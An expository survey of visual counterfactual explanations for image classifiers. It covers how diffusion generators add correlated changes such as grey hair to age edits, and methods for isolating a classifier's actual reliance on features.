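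The prior still influences what the images show. In the two-attribute model, maximising the mixed classifier's score minus the age-only classifier's score means following the weights $(0,0.6)$. The generator turns this into $(0.36,0.6)$, the same misleading difference as before. The faces would look older as well as greyer, although the two classifiers agree completely about age. The search can also only find disagreements on images that Stable Diffusion can produce.

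Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein addressed this by looking for real photographs that showed the same disagreement. They compared ConvNeXt with a classifier based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLIP classifier was not trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and assigned each image the class whose name fitted it best. The generated images suggested that it often responded to parts of a name. It classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the generated image showed the words in front of a starry background.

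Stable Diffusion could have contributed to these images, since it also uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts and might misinterpret the names in a similar way. The researchers therefore searched a large collection of internet images for similar pictures. They found many real examples of the errors with stone bridges and wooden tables. The other two errors were harder to confirm. ConvNeXt also classified some kinds of waffle as a waffle iron, so the classifiers did not always disagree. Few real pictures matched the "space bar" image.

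Replacing ConvNeXt with another ImageNet classifier led to much the same errors, which suggests that the errors come from the CLIP classifier. ImageNet's validation photographs, which were taken and selected without a generator, also support the bridge example. The CLIP classifier labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs as steel arch bridges.

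## How can the generator's share be isolated or removed?

Comparing two classifiers leaves the generator's correlations in both sets of edits. Researchers can deal with those correlations by retraining the generator without the suspected correlation, changing the suspected attribute directly, confining the edit to one region of the picture, or making the edit without a generator.

### Changing the generator

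In the two-attribute model, the edit at full noise depends on both the classifier's weights and the generator's correlation between age and grey hair. The table gives the change in age, then the change in hair, for two classifiers and two generators.

| Classifier | Generator with correlation 0.6 | Generator with correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Age only, weights (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Age and hair, weights (1, 0.6) | (1.36, 1.2) | (1, 0.6) |

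The edit $(1,0.6)$ can come from a classifier that ignores hair and a generator that turns it grey, or from a classifier that uses hair and a generator that adds no changes of its own. More generally, for any edit $e$ and any invertible generator covariance $S$, a classifier with weights $S^{-1}e$ gives exactly that edit, so recovering the classifier from the edit requires knowing the generator's correlations.

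With the uncorrelated generator, the edit equals the classifier's weights, and at lower noise levels it is a smaller multiple of them. This generator's edits also show when the classifier relies on a feature that the correlated generator's edits leave unchanged. For a classifier with weights $(1,-0.6)$, the edit does not change the hair when the correlation is 0.6, but darkens it when the correlation is 0.

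The test is to retrain the generator on photographs in which age and hair colour are unrelated, then repeat the edits with the same classifier, input photographs, settings and random noise. A fair comparison also needs a second generator trained on the same number of photographs with the correlation intact. Otherwise the edits might differ only because the retrained generator had a smaller training set than the original.

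Balancing labels is not enough to remove a correlation. In the two-attribute model, about 70% of the faces that look older than average also have greyer hair than average. Making all four combinations of young or old and dark or grey equally common means discarding about 40% of the photographs. This lowers the correlation only from 0.6 to about 0.41, because the oldest faces in the "old" group still tend to have the greyest hair. Finer categories would lower it further, but some combinations would have very few photographs.

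Partially reducing the correlation is still informative. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the hair change per unit of age falls from 0.60 to 0.40 for the age-only classifier, but only from 0.88 to 0.81 for the classifier that also uses hair.

Parafita and Vitrià (2019) conclude in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* that a generator used for counterfactuals must learn to make every possible change, including changes that are unlikely in the data. Face editors trained to produce realistic images get little training on rare combinations, such as a woman with a moustache, so they may fail to add the moustache or may make the face less feminine to accommodate it. C-VCE does not meet this requirement, because it almost always failed to add a beard to a woman's face.

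The main objection to retraining is that someone must first suspect and label the correlation. A generator retrained on data balanced for age and hair may still add earrings. Retraining can also change how the generator filters the classifier's gradient in ways unrelated to hair. There is little direct evidence for this approach. Zeid and Bender were better able to repair a tissue classifier after replacing generators trained for one task with broadly trained ones, but they also changed how the classifier guided the edits.

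### Changing one attribute directly

A counterfactual method searches for an image with a different label, and people then look at what changed. Parafita and Vitrià point out that some of those changes may be there only to make the real cause more likely, so a viewer can mistake them for the cause. In an intervention, the researcher first changes one attribute, such as the hair, while holding everything else fixed, and then reads the classifier's output.

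In the two-attribute model, adding one unit of grey hair at a fixed age changes the score by the weight on hair, which is 0 for the age-only classifier and 0.6 for the other. The correlation between age and hair does not affect the result.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this quantity for a yes-or-no attribute $C$ and a classifier $f$, averaged over images $I$:

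$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means the researcher gives every image the attribute, whatever else the image contains. This differs from comparing images that happen to have the attribute with images that don't.

The researchers tested the difference on simple pictures of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the training data linked orientation to colour. Because they could recolour any bar exactly, the researchers knew the true effect of colour. The table compares that effect with three estimates.

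| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Red minus green, no intervention | Generated pairs | Edited test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the classifier did not use colour at all, but its average output still differed by 0.21 between red and green bars because more of the red bars were horizontal.

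The last two columns use a variational autoencoder that takes the class and the colour as inputs. For the generated pairs, it decoded the same code once in each colour, and the estimates were close to the true effect. For the edited images, it encoded an existing picture and decoded it in the other colour, which is closer to what a counterfactual does. Those estimates missed half of the true effect in one case and nearly all of it in another. A generator can therefore hide a classifier's reliance on an attribute even when the researcher chooses that attribute.

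Goyal and colleagues warn that their generator can also learn links between attributes, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles. They propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless, randomly placed mark should have almost none. On coloured digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and the second gave 0.003. The second check is too easy for the age-and-hair problem, since a random mark has no correlations for the generator to reproduce. A more demanding check would run a second age classifier on only the part of the picture without hair. If a hair edit changes that classifier's output, the edit has also altered the face.

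Their results on CelebA contain a similar check. They trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex and used StarGAN, an older image editor, to change hair to or from blond. The edits had an effect of 0.523 on a classifier trained on data where 99% of women and 1% of men were blond, and 0.049 on one trained on data where the shares were 60% and 40%. If the same StarGAN model made both sets of edits, it can't have made the faces much more feminine, because the second classifier would have responded to that too.

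*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used interventions to test a classifier that rates attractiveness in CelebA photographs. Pale skin affected the classifier's output, but wearing a necklace did not. These results are reliable only to the extent that the generator can change skin tone without changing anything else.

Parafita and Vitrià avoided using a generator by working with a data set of 480,000 computer-drawn rooms that contained every combination of object, colours and viewpoint. To change one factor, they looked up the picture that differed only in that factor. They had sampled the training data so that wall colour correlated with the class without being caused by it. For one misclassified picture, changing the floor colour was the only single-factor change that corrected the label. This lookup isn't possible with photographs of faces, which don't come in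 sets that contain every combination.

When no clean edit is available, measuring the unwanted changes can make up for it. An age edit from the correlated generator changes age and hair by $(1,0.6)$, and a hair edit changes them by $(0.6,1)$. Suppose the classifier's score rises by 1 for the age edit and by 0.6 for the hair edit. Its weights must then satisfy

$$w_1+0.6\,w_2=1,\qquad 0.6\,w_1+w_2=0.6$$

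The only solution is $w=(1,0)$, so the classifier ignores hair even though both edits changed it. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same principle when they fitted a regression to human ratings of their generated faces. They say the effects must be roughly additive, and the regression must include every relevant attribute except those influenced by the attribute being tested. Their 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

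### DiDAE's search for attributes

Direct intervention tests an attribute that someone already suspects. DiDAE, a method from Bender, Kunz and colleagues, can also search for attributes. It narrows thousands of directions to a short list, then tests the most promising edits on the real classifier.

It starts from CLIP, which turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, $z$. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each such list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, supplies 6,144 candidate directions. If $c_k$ is the amount of direction $v_k$ in the image, DiDAE edits the list by

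$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

The new amount $c_k'$ is the largest or smallest value in a set of validation images. A generator conditioned on $z'$ then generates the image, using a noise code from the original image to preserve pose, layout and texture.

When the step is limited to values seen in real images, moving along a direction the classifier doesn't use fails to flip the label. An earlier version, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), could keep moving along a direction until the score of a linear copy of the classifier reversed. The copy could therefore flip even when the classifier hardly used that direction, because the step could become very large.

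To rank the directions, DiDAE first fits a linear copy of the classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the directions with nonzero weights as candidates. For each image and candidate direction $v_k$, it checks whether the edit would flip the linear copy's prediction. If so, it generates the edited image and checks whether the real classifier's prediction flips too. It then encodes the edited image and checks that the amount of $v_k$ rose or fell as intended. Only edits that pass all three checks count as verified flips.

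This was tested on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with no planted shortcut. Four directions produced verified flips. The first, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The second involved rail tracks and produced 40 verified flips, and the third involved graffiti. Earlier research had identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but not rail tracks.

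The edits behind the tracks result often redrew the whole scene as a view along the rails, sometimes with no car in it, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. Because the classifier had only two labels to choose from, this suggests that something about the scene favours "freight car", though not necessarily the rails. Retraining the classifier with these edits raised its average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak support because the test set had only 28 freight cars with tracks, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points.

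A test with a planted shortcut is more convincing. The researchers trained another classifier on fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips of the linear copy, 109 of the real classifier and 92 verified flips. The additional checks changed the ranking a great deal, since a direction labelled "hertfordshire" had 309 flips of the linear copy but only four verified ones. Reliance on the jet should have caused errors on images without one, and retraining raised accuracy on those images from 93.4% to 98.1%. However, the researchers had used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training photographs, and shortcuts in ordinary data may not match any single direction so well.

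Verification can also miss changes that the generator adds. If DiDAE edits grey hair and its generator also makes the face look older, the label may flip because of the apparent age. The flip still counts as verified because the amount of grey hair changed as intended. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the check confirms only that the intended component moved. Requiring apparent age to stay within a narrow range would make the check stricter.

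The opposite mistake can also happen when a classifier uses two features about equally. Changing one leaves the other as evidence for the original class, and the researchers describe the result as close to a coin toss. An auditor should therefore record how much the classifier's output changed, even if the label did not flip.

### Restricting the edit to a region

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) starts with an edit in which an existing method turned a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so it did not explain the new label. The paper's own method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a chosen region. Editing only the head flipped the label, and so did editing only the body.

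A user can draw the region to edit, or a segmentation model can find it from a word such as "cat". RCSB can also choose the region automatically from a heat map of the classifier's sensitivity, by adding up the values in small squares and keeping the squares with the highest totals. A generator trained to fill in missing parts of pictures then redraws the region and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The generator usually starts from a partly noised version of the original content, and the classifier's gradient guides it at each step.

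If an edit changes only the pixels inside a mask and the label flips, something inside the mask caused the flip. Hair and wrinkles mostly occupy different parts of a photograph, so restricting an age edit to the skin keeps it from turning the hair grey. In the two-attribute model at full noise, fixing the hair leaves the age with a variance of $1-r^2=0.64$. The edit to (age, hair) changes from $(1,0.6)$ to $(0.64,0)$, so reaching the same age takes about 1.6 times as much guidance.

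Sobieski and colleagues go further and write that such edits allow causal conclusions about the model's reasoning. Those conclusions hold only for the region as a whole, because the generator can make several changes within it. A mask over the hair, for example, doesn't stop the generator from thinning the hair while turning it grey. In their own example, lemons edited towards "orange" became more orange and the label changed. If their texture also changed, the mask could not show which change had affected the label.

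Flipping a label by editing a region also doesn't show that the original decision depended on that region. When 10% of the picture could change, edits to automatically chosen regions flipped 94.7% of labels between zebra and sorrel and all the labels in two pairs of cat species or breeds. But when the researchers paired photographs at random with masks covering 10% to 20% of the picture, 87.6% to 96.9% of the labels still flipped. They present this as evidence of versatility, but it also means that edits almost anywhere can change the label, so a successful edit of the hair would not by itself show that hair was important to the original decision. Comparing it with edits to other regions of the same size would help.

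*FiRe* argues that a fixed region may not adapt as the evidence for the target class changes during the edit. A fixed region is still useful for testing one suspected attribute, because it defines what the researcher has changed. *CLEAR* (2026) is more flexible. It splits the classifier's guidance into a part that agrees with the generator's current direction and a part that conflicts with it, adjusts only the conflicting part, and preserves regions that don't matter to the decision. If the adjustment weakens the conflicting part, it could hide a feature that the classifier uses but the generator's direction opposes, as LDCE's filter can.

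### Editing without a generator

Kelly and colleagues remove the generator altogether. Their method takes its material from scans that the classifier itself labelled as showing a tumour.

For each of those scans, the tool ReX covers different combinations of regions and records which uncovered parts are enough to keep the label "tumour". Repeating this with smaller and smaller regions gives a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. A stricter version, called a complete explanation, also requires that covering these pixels in the original scan changes the label.

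To edit a healthy-labelled scan, the method finds the most similar tumour-labelled scan and lists the pixel values in its explanation. It places a small rectangle on the healthy-labelled scan at the corresponding location, or wherever a doctor chooses. It then shifts each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value on the list, running the classifier after every step. If the label doesn't change, the method tries a larger rectangle. It stops when the label flips or the image has moved too far from the original. A final step can smooth the rectangle's edges.

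The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. With complete explanations, the method flipped the labels of 85% of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At strict limits like these, it did better than a method based on a generative adversarial network and one based on diffusion. The diffusion method also flipped labels, but its brain scans were much further from the originals. On skin images, both generator-based methods had higher success rates once larger changes were allowed.

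These results show that small edits made without a generator can flip the classifiers. Small edits don't necessarily reveal what the classifiers normally use, since adversarial examples are also close to the original. A rectangle of altered pixels is unlike anything in a real scan, and the rectangle's edges or brightness may be what flips the label. One control would be to move the same pixels equally far towards values from healthy tissue. If the label flips just as often, the flips were not caused by the tumour values.

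Kelly and colleagues accept unrealistic edits because if a small change that no doctor would call a tumour produces the label "tumour", it exposes a fault in the classifier. That justifies using the method to find weaknesses, but it doesn't establish what drives the classifier's decisions on ordinary scans. They also note that the method depends on a varied set of reference images, and they have not yet tested whether doctors find the results useful.

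The method would only partly suit the age-and-hair case, because it transfers pixel values without their arrangement. It can transfer grey hair, which is largely a matter of colour, but not wrinkles, which are a pattern of fine lines. An audit that used only this method might find reliance on hair and miss reliance on wrinkles.

### An audit of the age-and-hair edit

Suppose a diffusion counterfactual has changed a classifier's label from "young" to "old" by adding wrinkles and grey hair, and an auditor wants to know whether the classifier uses hair colour. The auditor can start with the tests that take the least effort.

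The auditor first repeats the edit with several random seeds, then runs the generator with the same seeds but without guidance. If the hair turns grey just as often without guidance, the generator's reconstruction explains it. If it turns grey only with guidance, the cause is still unclear, because the guidance may have acted on the hair directly or only on wrinkles, which tend to appear with grey hair. The auditor can also run the random-classifier test at this stage, but it doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities either.

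The second step separates the two attributes. The auditor uses a mask to recolour only the hair in the original photograph and to restore the original hair colour in the edited one. Together with the original and the finished edit, this makes four pictures. The table shows invented outputs for two classifiers, where an output above 0.5 means "old".

| Face | Hair | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
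| Original | Original colour | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original | Grey | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Aged | Original colour | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Aged | Grey | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both classifiers give the finished edit the same output. Classifier A hardly responds to hair colour, and the wrinkled face is enough to flip its label. Classifier B responds strongly to hair colour, and its label flips only when the hair is grey. As a control, the auditor recolours the hair from one natural shade to another. If that raises the output as much as grey does, the classifier is probably responding to the recolouring itself. The auditor repeats the test on a few hundred photographs, because a classifier may use hair colour for some faces and not for others.

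The third step is to repeat the edits with a generator trained on data in which age and hair colour are unrelated. This takes much more work, but it tests both the explanation for the grey hair and the classifier's reliance on hair colour.

| Does recolouring change the output? | Does the new generator still turn the hair grey? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The first generator's correlation added the grey hair |
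| No | Yes | A helper classifier, a leftover correlation, or another property of the hair, such as thinning |
| Yes | Yes | The classifier relies on hair colour |
| Yes | No | The classifier uses hair colour a little, but most of the grey came from the first generator |

In the second case, the auditor can run the method without its helper, then thin the hair without changing its colour. In the third, the first generator may still have exaggerated the change. For the classifier with weights $(1,0.6)$, removing the correlation reduces the hair change per unit of age from 0.88 to 0.60, so the generator added about a third of the grey hair.

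If the results suggest that something other than hair and wrinkles contributed to the flip, the auditor can look for candidate attributes using DiDAE's ranking or a series of region-restricted edits. The auditor then repeats the second step for each candidate, substituting it for hair colour.

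## Should an edit follow the correlations in the data or only the classifier's reliance?

The audit counts grey hair as an error if the generator added it and the classifier does not use it. Some researchers would count it as a merit, because older people usually have greyer hair and a convincing picture of an older person should show it. The disagreement is partly about how classifiers behave on unusual images and partly about what an explanation is for.

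### The case for realistic edits

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues already restrict counterfactuals to realistic images in their optimisation problem. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) turns this restriction into a threshold, $q_y(\tilde x)\ge\varepsilon$, where $q_y$ is the distribution of real images in the target class $y$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. An image that would hardly ever occur in the target class does not count as a counterfactual, even if the classifier assigns it to that class.

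The main reason for such a condition, as Delzer and Bender explain, is that neural networks behave very unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. So a classifier's response to a face that could not appear in a photograph may reveal little about how the classifier labels real photographs.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* goes further, presenting the fact that C-VCE almost never managed to add a beard to a woman's face as respect for the data, in contrast to the rival method's "forced" edits. It even calls a bearded woman a statistical impossibility. But CelebA's lack of bearded women does not make them impossible, and a classifier may well have to label one.

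Sevellec and colleagues' definition is more permissive than that. In the two-attribute model, suppose that a face counts as old when $x_1>0$, and that $\varepsilon$ excludes the most unusual 5% of old faces. The edit starts from a young face with dark hair, $(-1,-1)$. With a correlation of 0.6, the nearest counterfactual lies just past $(0,-1)$, with the hair unchanged. This face easily meets the condition, because nearly half of all old faces are at least as unusual. The condition forces the hair to change only if the correlation is above about 0.91.

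The edit adds grey hair under a stronger requirement, that it be a typical draw from the target class. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) defines plausibility this way. A generator that samples from its prior also comes closer to this requirement than to the threshold. The argument about unpredictable behaviour supports the threshold, but it doesn't justify turning the hair grey when old people with dark hair are common enough.

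Realistic counterfactuals might also be easier to learn from. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested this in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* with 100 people recruited online. Participants played a game in which they fed aliens five kinds of plant and had to work out which diet made the herd grow. After every second choice, the game showed them a better diet. One group saw the closest diet that would have improved the result, and the other saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data.

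The first group learned more, although the researchers had expected the second group to do better. The two groups rated the explanations about equally. However, the players could read every change in the closest diets, while the closest change to an image may be invisible. The full data set also contained every combination of plants equally often, so the study did not test whether correlated features should change together.

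### The case for faithful edits

Altmeyer and colleagues object that a separate generator, rather than the classifier, determines what the target class looks like. They trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The classifier labelled each result a 7 with very high confidence, but the three images looked very different. The most convincing one came from REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and the researchers point out that its realism may come more from the autoencoder than from the classifier.

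They therefore define a faithful counterfactual as a draw from the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for the target class:

$$p_\theta(x\mid y)\propto\exp\big(f_y(x)\big)$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $y$. To sample from it, they start with random values and repeatedly move towards a higher score while adding a little noise. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from such samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class. Their own method, ECCCo, searches for counterfactuals with a high target score and low uncertainty, without a generator.

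The table shows results for two kinds of classifier on Californian housing data. The second, a joint energy model, learns to model the inputs as well as classify them. Lower values are better.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
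| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary networks, the more faithful counterfactuals were much less plausible. For the joint energy models, the two methods gave similar results, which supports the researchers' view that faithfulness and plausibility coincide when a classifier has learned the data well. The comparison somewhat favours ECCCo, because ECCCo raises the same score used to generate the samples for measuring unfaithfulness. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training classifiers so that their faithful counterfactuals are also plausible, which could improve future classifiers but does not help explain an existing one.

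Faithfulness in this sense is also different from reliance. Suppose a joint energy model has learned the faces of the two-attribute model perfectly, and its scores are

$$f_{\text{old}}(x)=\log p(x)+\tfrac12x_1,\qquad f_{\text{young}}(x)=\log p(x)-\tfrac12x_1$$

The label depends only on the difference between the scores, which is $x_1$, so the classifier does not rely on hair. But its learned distribution for "old", $p(x)\exp(\tfrac12x_1)$, has mean $(0.5,0.3)$, and its distribution for "young" has mean $(-0.5,-0.3)$. Moving from the "young" mean to the "old" mean changes age and hair by $(1,0.6)$, the same edit that the correlated generator produced. The grey hair is therefore faithful to the classifier's learned distribution of old faces.

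*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) also cites Altmeyer and colleagues' argument for putting faithfulness before plausibility, but its method, Mirror-CFE, stays closer to the classifier's decision. Mirror-CFE takes the features that the classifier computes just before its last layer and moves them straight across that layer's boundary to their mirror image, as Atad and colleagues did with a diffusion autoencoder's codes. A decoder turns each point along the way into a picture, so the user can watch the image change.

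The path through the features depends only on the classifier, but the decoded pictures also depend on a learned prior, because Chowdhury and colleagues train the decoder partly to make its images look real. Another training term limits the prior's influence by running the classifier on the decoded picture and penalising any difference from the intended features. If the decoder turned the hair grey, this term would discourage the change only to the extent that hair colour affects the features.

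Mirror-CFE also produces adversarial edits. The researchers describe the first image to flip the label as adversarial in two of their three clothing examples and in their blood-cell example. The changes became visible closer to the mirror image. The researchers tested for adversarial patterns by blurring the images, but this did not reveal the problem, since about 99% of the first images to flip kept their new label on both data sets.

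Kelly and colleagues accept odd-looking images because an audit examines the classifier's decision, not the disease. One of their examples is a brain scan with a tumour that the classifier missed. A doctor already knows what tumours look like, but may not know what would have made this classifier detect one.

They also found a sign that realistic edits can hide differences between patients. Images edited by a generative adversarial network were much more alike than the original scans, and the diffusion method showed a similar trend for skin lesions. The researchers suspect that the adversarial network had learned one narrow transformation and applied it to every patient.

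An edit can often satisfy both sides. Bender, Kunz and colleagues require a faithful counterfactual to follow the direction the classifier responds to, to be realistic, and to have realistic neighbours that receive the new label. For the age-only classifier, an older face with unchanged hair can meet all three conditions. The conditions conflict in Dombrowski and colleagues' data set of large circles and small squares, where an edit that changes only the size is unrealistic.

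### The same dispute about feature attribution

Researchers had already argued over this question for feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A common method uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing a model's expected output when only some features, $S$, are known. The observational expectation, $\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, uses the known features to predict the unknown ones. The interventional expectation, $\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, sets the known features and leaves the others at their usual distribution.

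The age-only classifier, whose score is $x_1$, shows the difference. The face to be explained is old and grey-haired, $(1,1)$, and the correlation is again 0.6.

| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score, age known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected score, hair known | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expected score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for age | 1 | 0.7 |
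| Credit for hair | 0 | 0.3 |

Under the observational method, hair adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.3. Hair gets credit because it helps predict age, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without body mass index as an input. The observational method still credited body mass index, because the index correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used.

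*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that the right method depends on the application. In a model of loan defaults, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking was interventional than when it was observational. The biological example used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response caused by 40 of them. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model had picked only some genes from each correlated group. The interventional ranking improved when the model was a different kind of regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. So someone interested in the data can change the model instead of the explanation method.

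Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the observational method, arguing that ignoring correlations can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes. If a lender's model left out race but used postcode, which correlates with it, the observational method would attribute part of the output to race. That is useful for finding unequal treatment, but it doesn't show whether changing race alone would alter the output.

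Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for the interventional side. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on a sensitive attribute such as race for realistic inputs, but behave differently on unrealistic ones. Interventional Shapley values mix features into unrealistic combinations, so they can give race no credit. A developer could try to deceive an audit based on unnatural image edits in the same way. This is a good reason to test classifiers on realistic images, but those include uncommon ones, such as a young person with grey hair, so it doesn't justify making every attribute follow its correlations.

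### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) relies entirely on the data and uses no classifier. It starts with two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and uses StyleGAN2 as the generator. A network splits each image's code into a common part, shared by both sets, and a salient part, specific to one of them. Swapping the salient parts produces the counterfactuals.

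They present the method as less sensitive to classifier biases, such as reliance on shortcuts. They used a classifier only to score the results. The table compares the method's flip rates on the brain scans with those of methods that use a classifier to make their edits.

| Method | Adding a tumour | Removing a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | 94.7% | 74.1% |
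| FastDiME | 90.5% | 69.6% |

He and Gori's images also had the best quality scores. But the method would have produced the same images for any classifier, so they cannot be used to explain how this one differs from others. If one classifier recognises tumours by brightness and another by outline, a convincing new tumour will probably flip both predictions. The high flip rate shows that the classifier recognises the edited images, but not which features it relies on to do so.

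The images show how the two sets differ, including through shortcuts in the data, as far as the generator can represent those differences. During training, a second network tries to tell from the common part which set an image came from, and the method learns to make this impossible. If all the tumour scans came from a hospital with darker images, the second network could identify the set from darkness, so training would push darkness into the salient part. Swapping that part would then change the darkness too. The method avoids a classifier's individual quirks, but not the correlations from which classifiers learn shortcuts. He and Gori did not test it with a planted shortcut, but they acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique split and the method cannot discover causes.

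Such images can still be useful as test inputs. If a classifier keeps its old label after a convincing swap, it may rely on something the swap left unchanged.

### Which standard suits which use

Someone looking for shortcuts needs edits that break correlations. The chest X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung were realistic and rare, and they exposed the shortcut in a classifier that had looked accurate on ordinary scans. A generator that avoids rare combinations would not have produced them. The edits still need to be realistic, because otherwise the classifier may be reacting to a badly drawn edit.

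For robustness testing, the right standard for an edit depends on which images the classifier might receive. If strangers can upload images, an invisible pattern that flips the label is a real weakness, and a search restricted to realistic images would miss it. If the classifier only receives scans from one hospital's machines, image faults those machines can produce matter more than patterns an attacker would have to design.

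A person affected by a decision, such as Wachter and colleagues' loan applicant, needs to know what would change the decision of the model in use. Suppose that people with higher incomes more often own cars, but the bank's model does not use car ownership. A counterfactual that followed this correlation would include buying a car, which would cost the applicant money without affecting the decision. The applicant also needs to know what else would change as a result of following the advice. For example, taking a better-paid job might mean moving house, and the model might use the address. Predicting such changes requires knowledge of cause and effect, which correlations alone do not establish.

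Accompanying changes are most useful to someone who wants to know how two classes differ. A student learning to tell two kinds of white blood cell apart should see all the typical differences, whether or not a particular classifier uses them. When He and Gori edited images from one such cell type to another, the edits changed the cells' staining but kept their general layout. But a difference between two laboratories' staining methods could appear in the edits just as easily, so the student would still need an expert to identify which differences come from the cells themselves.
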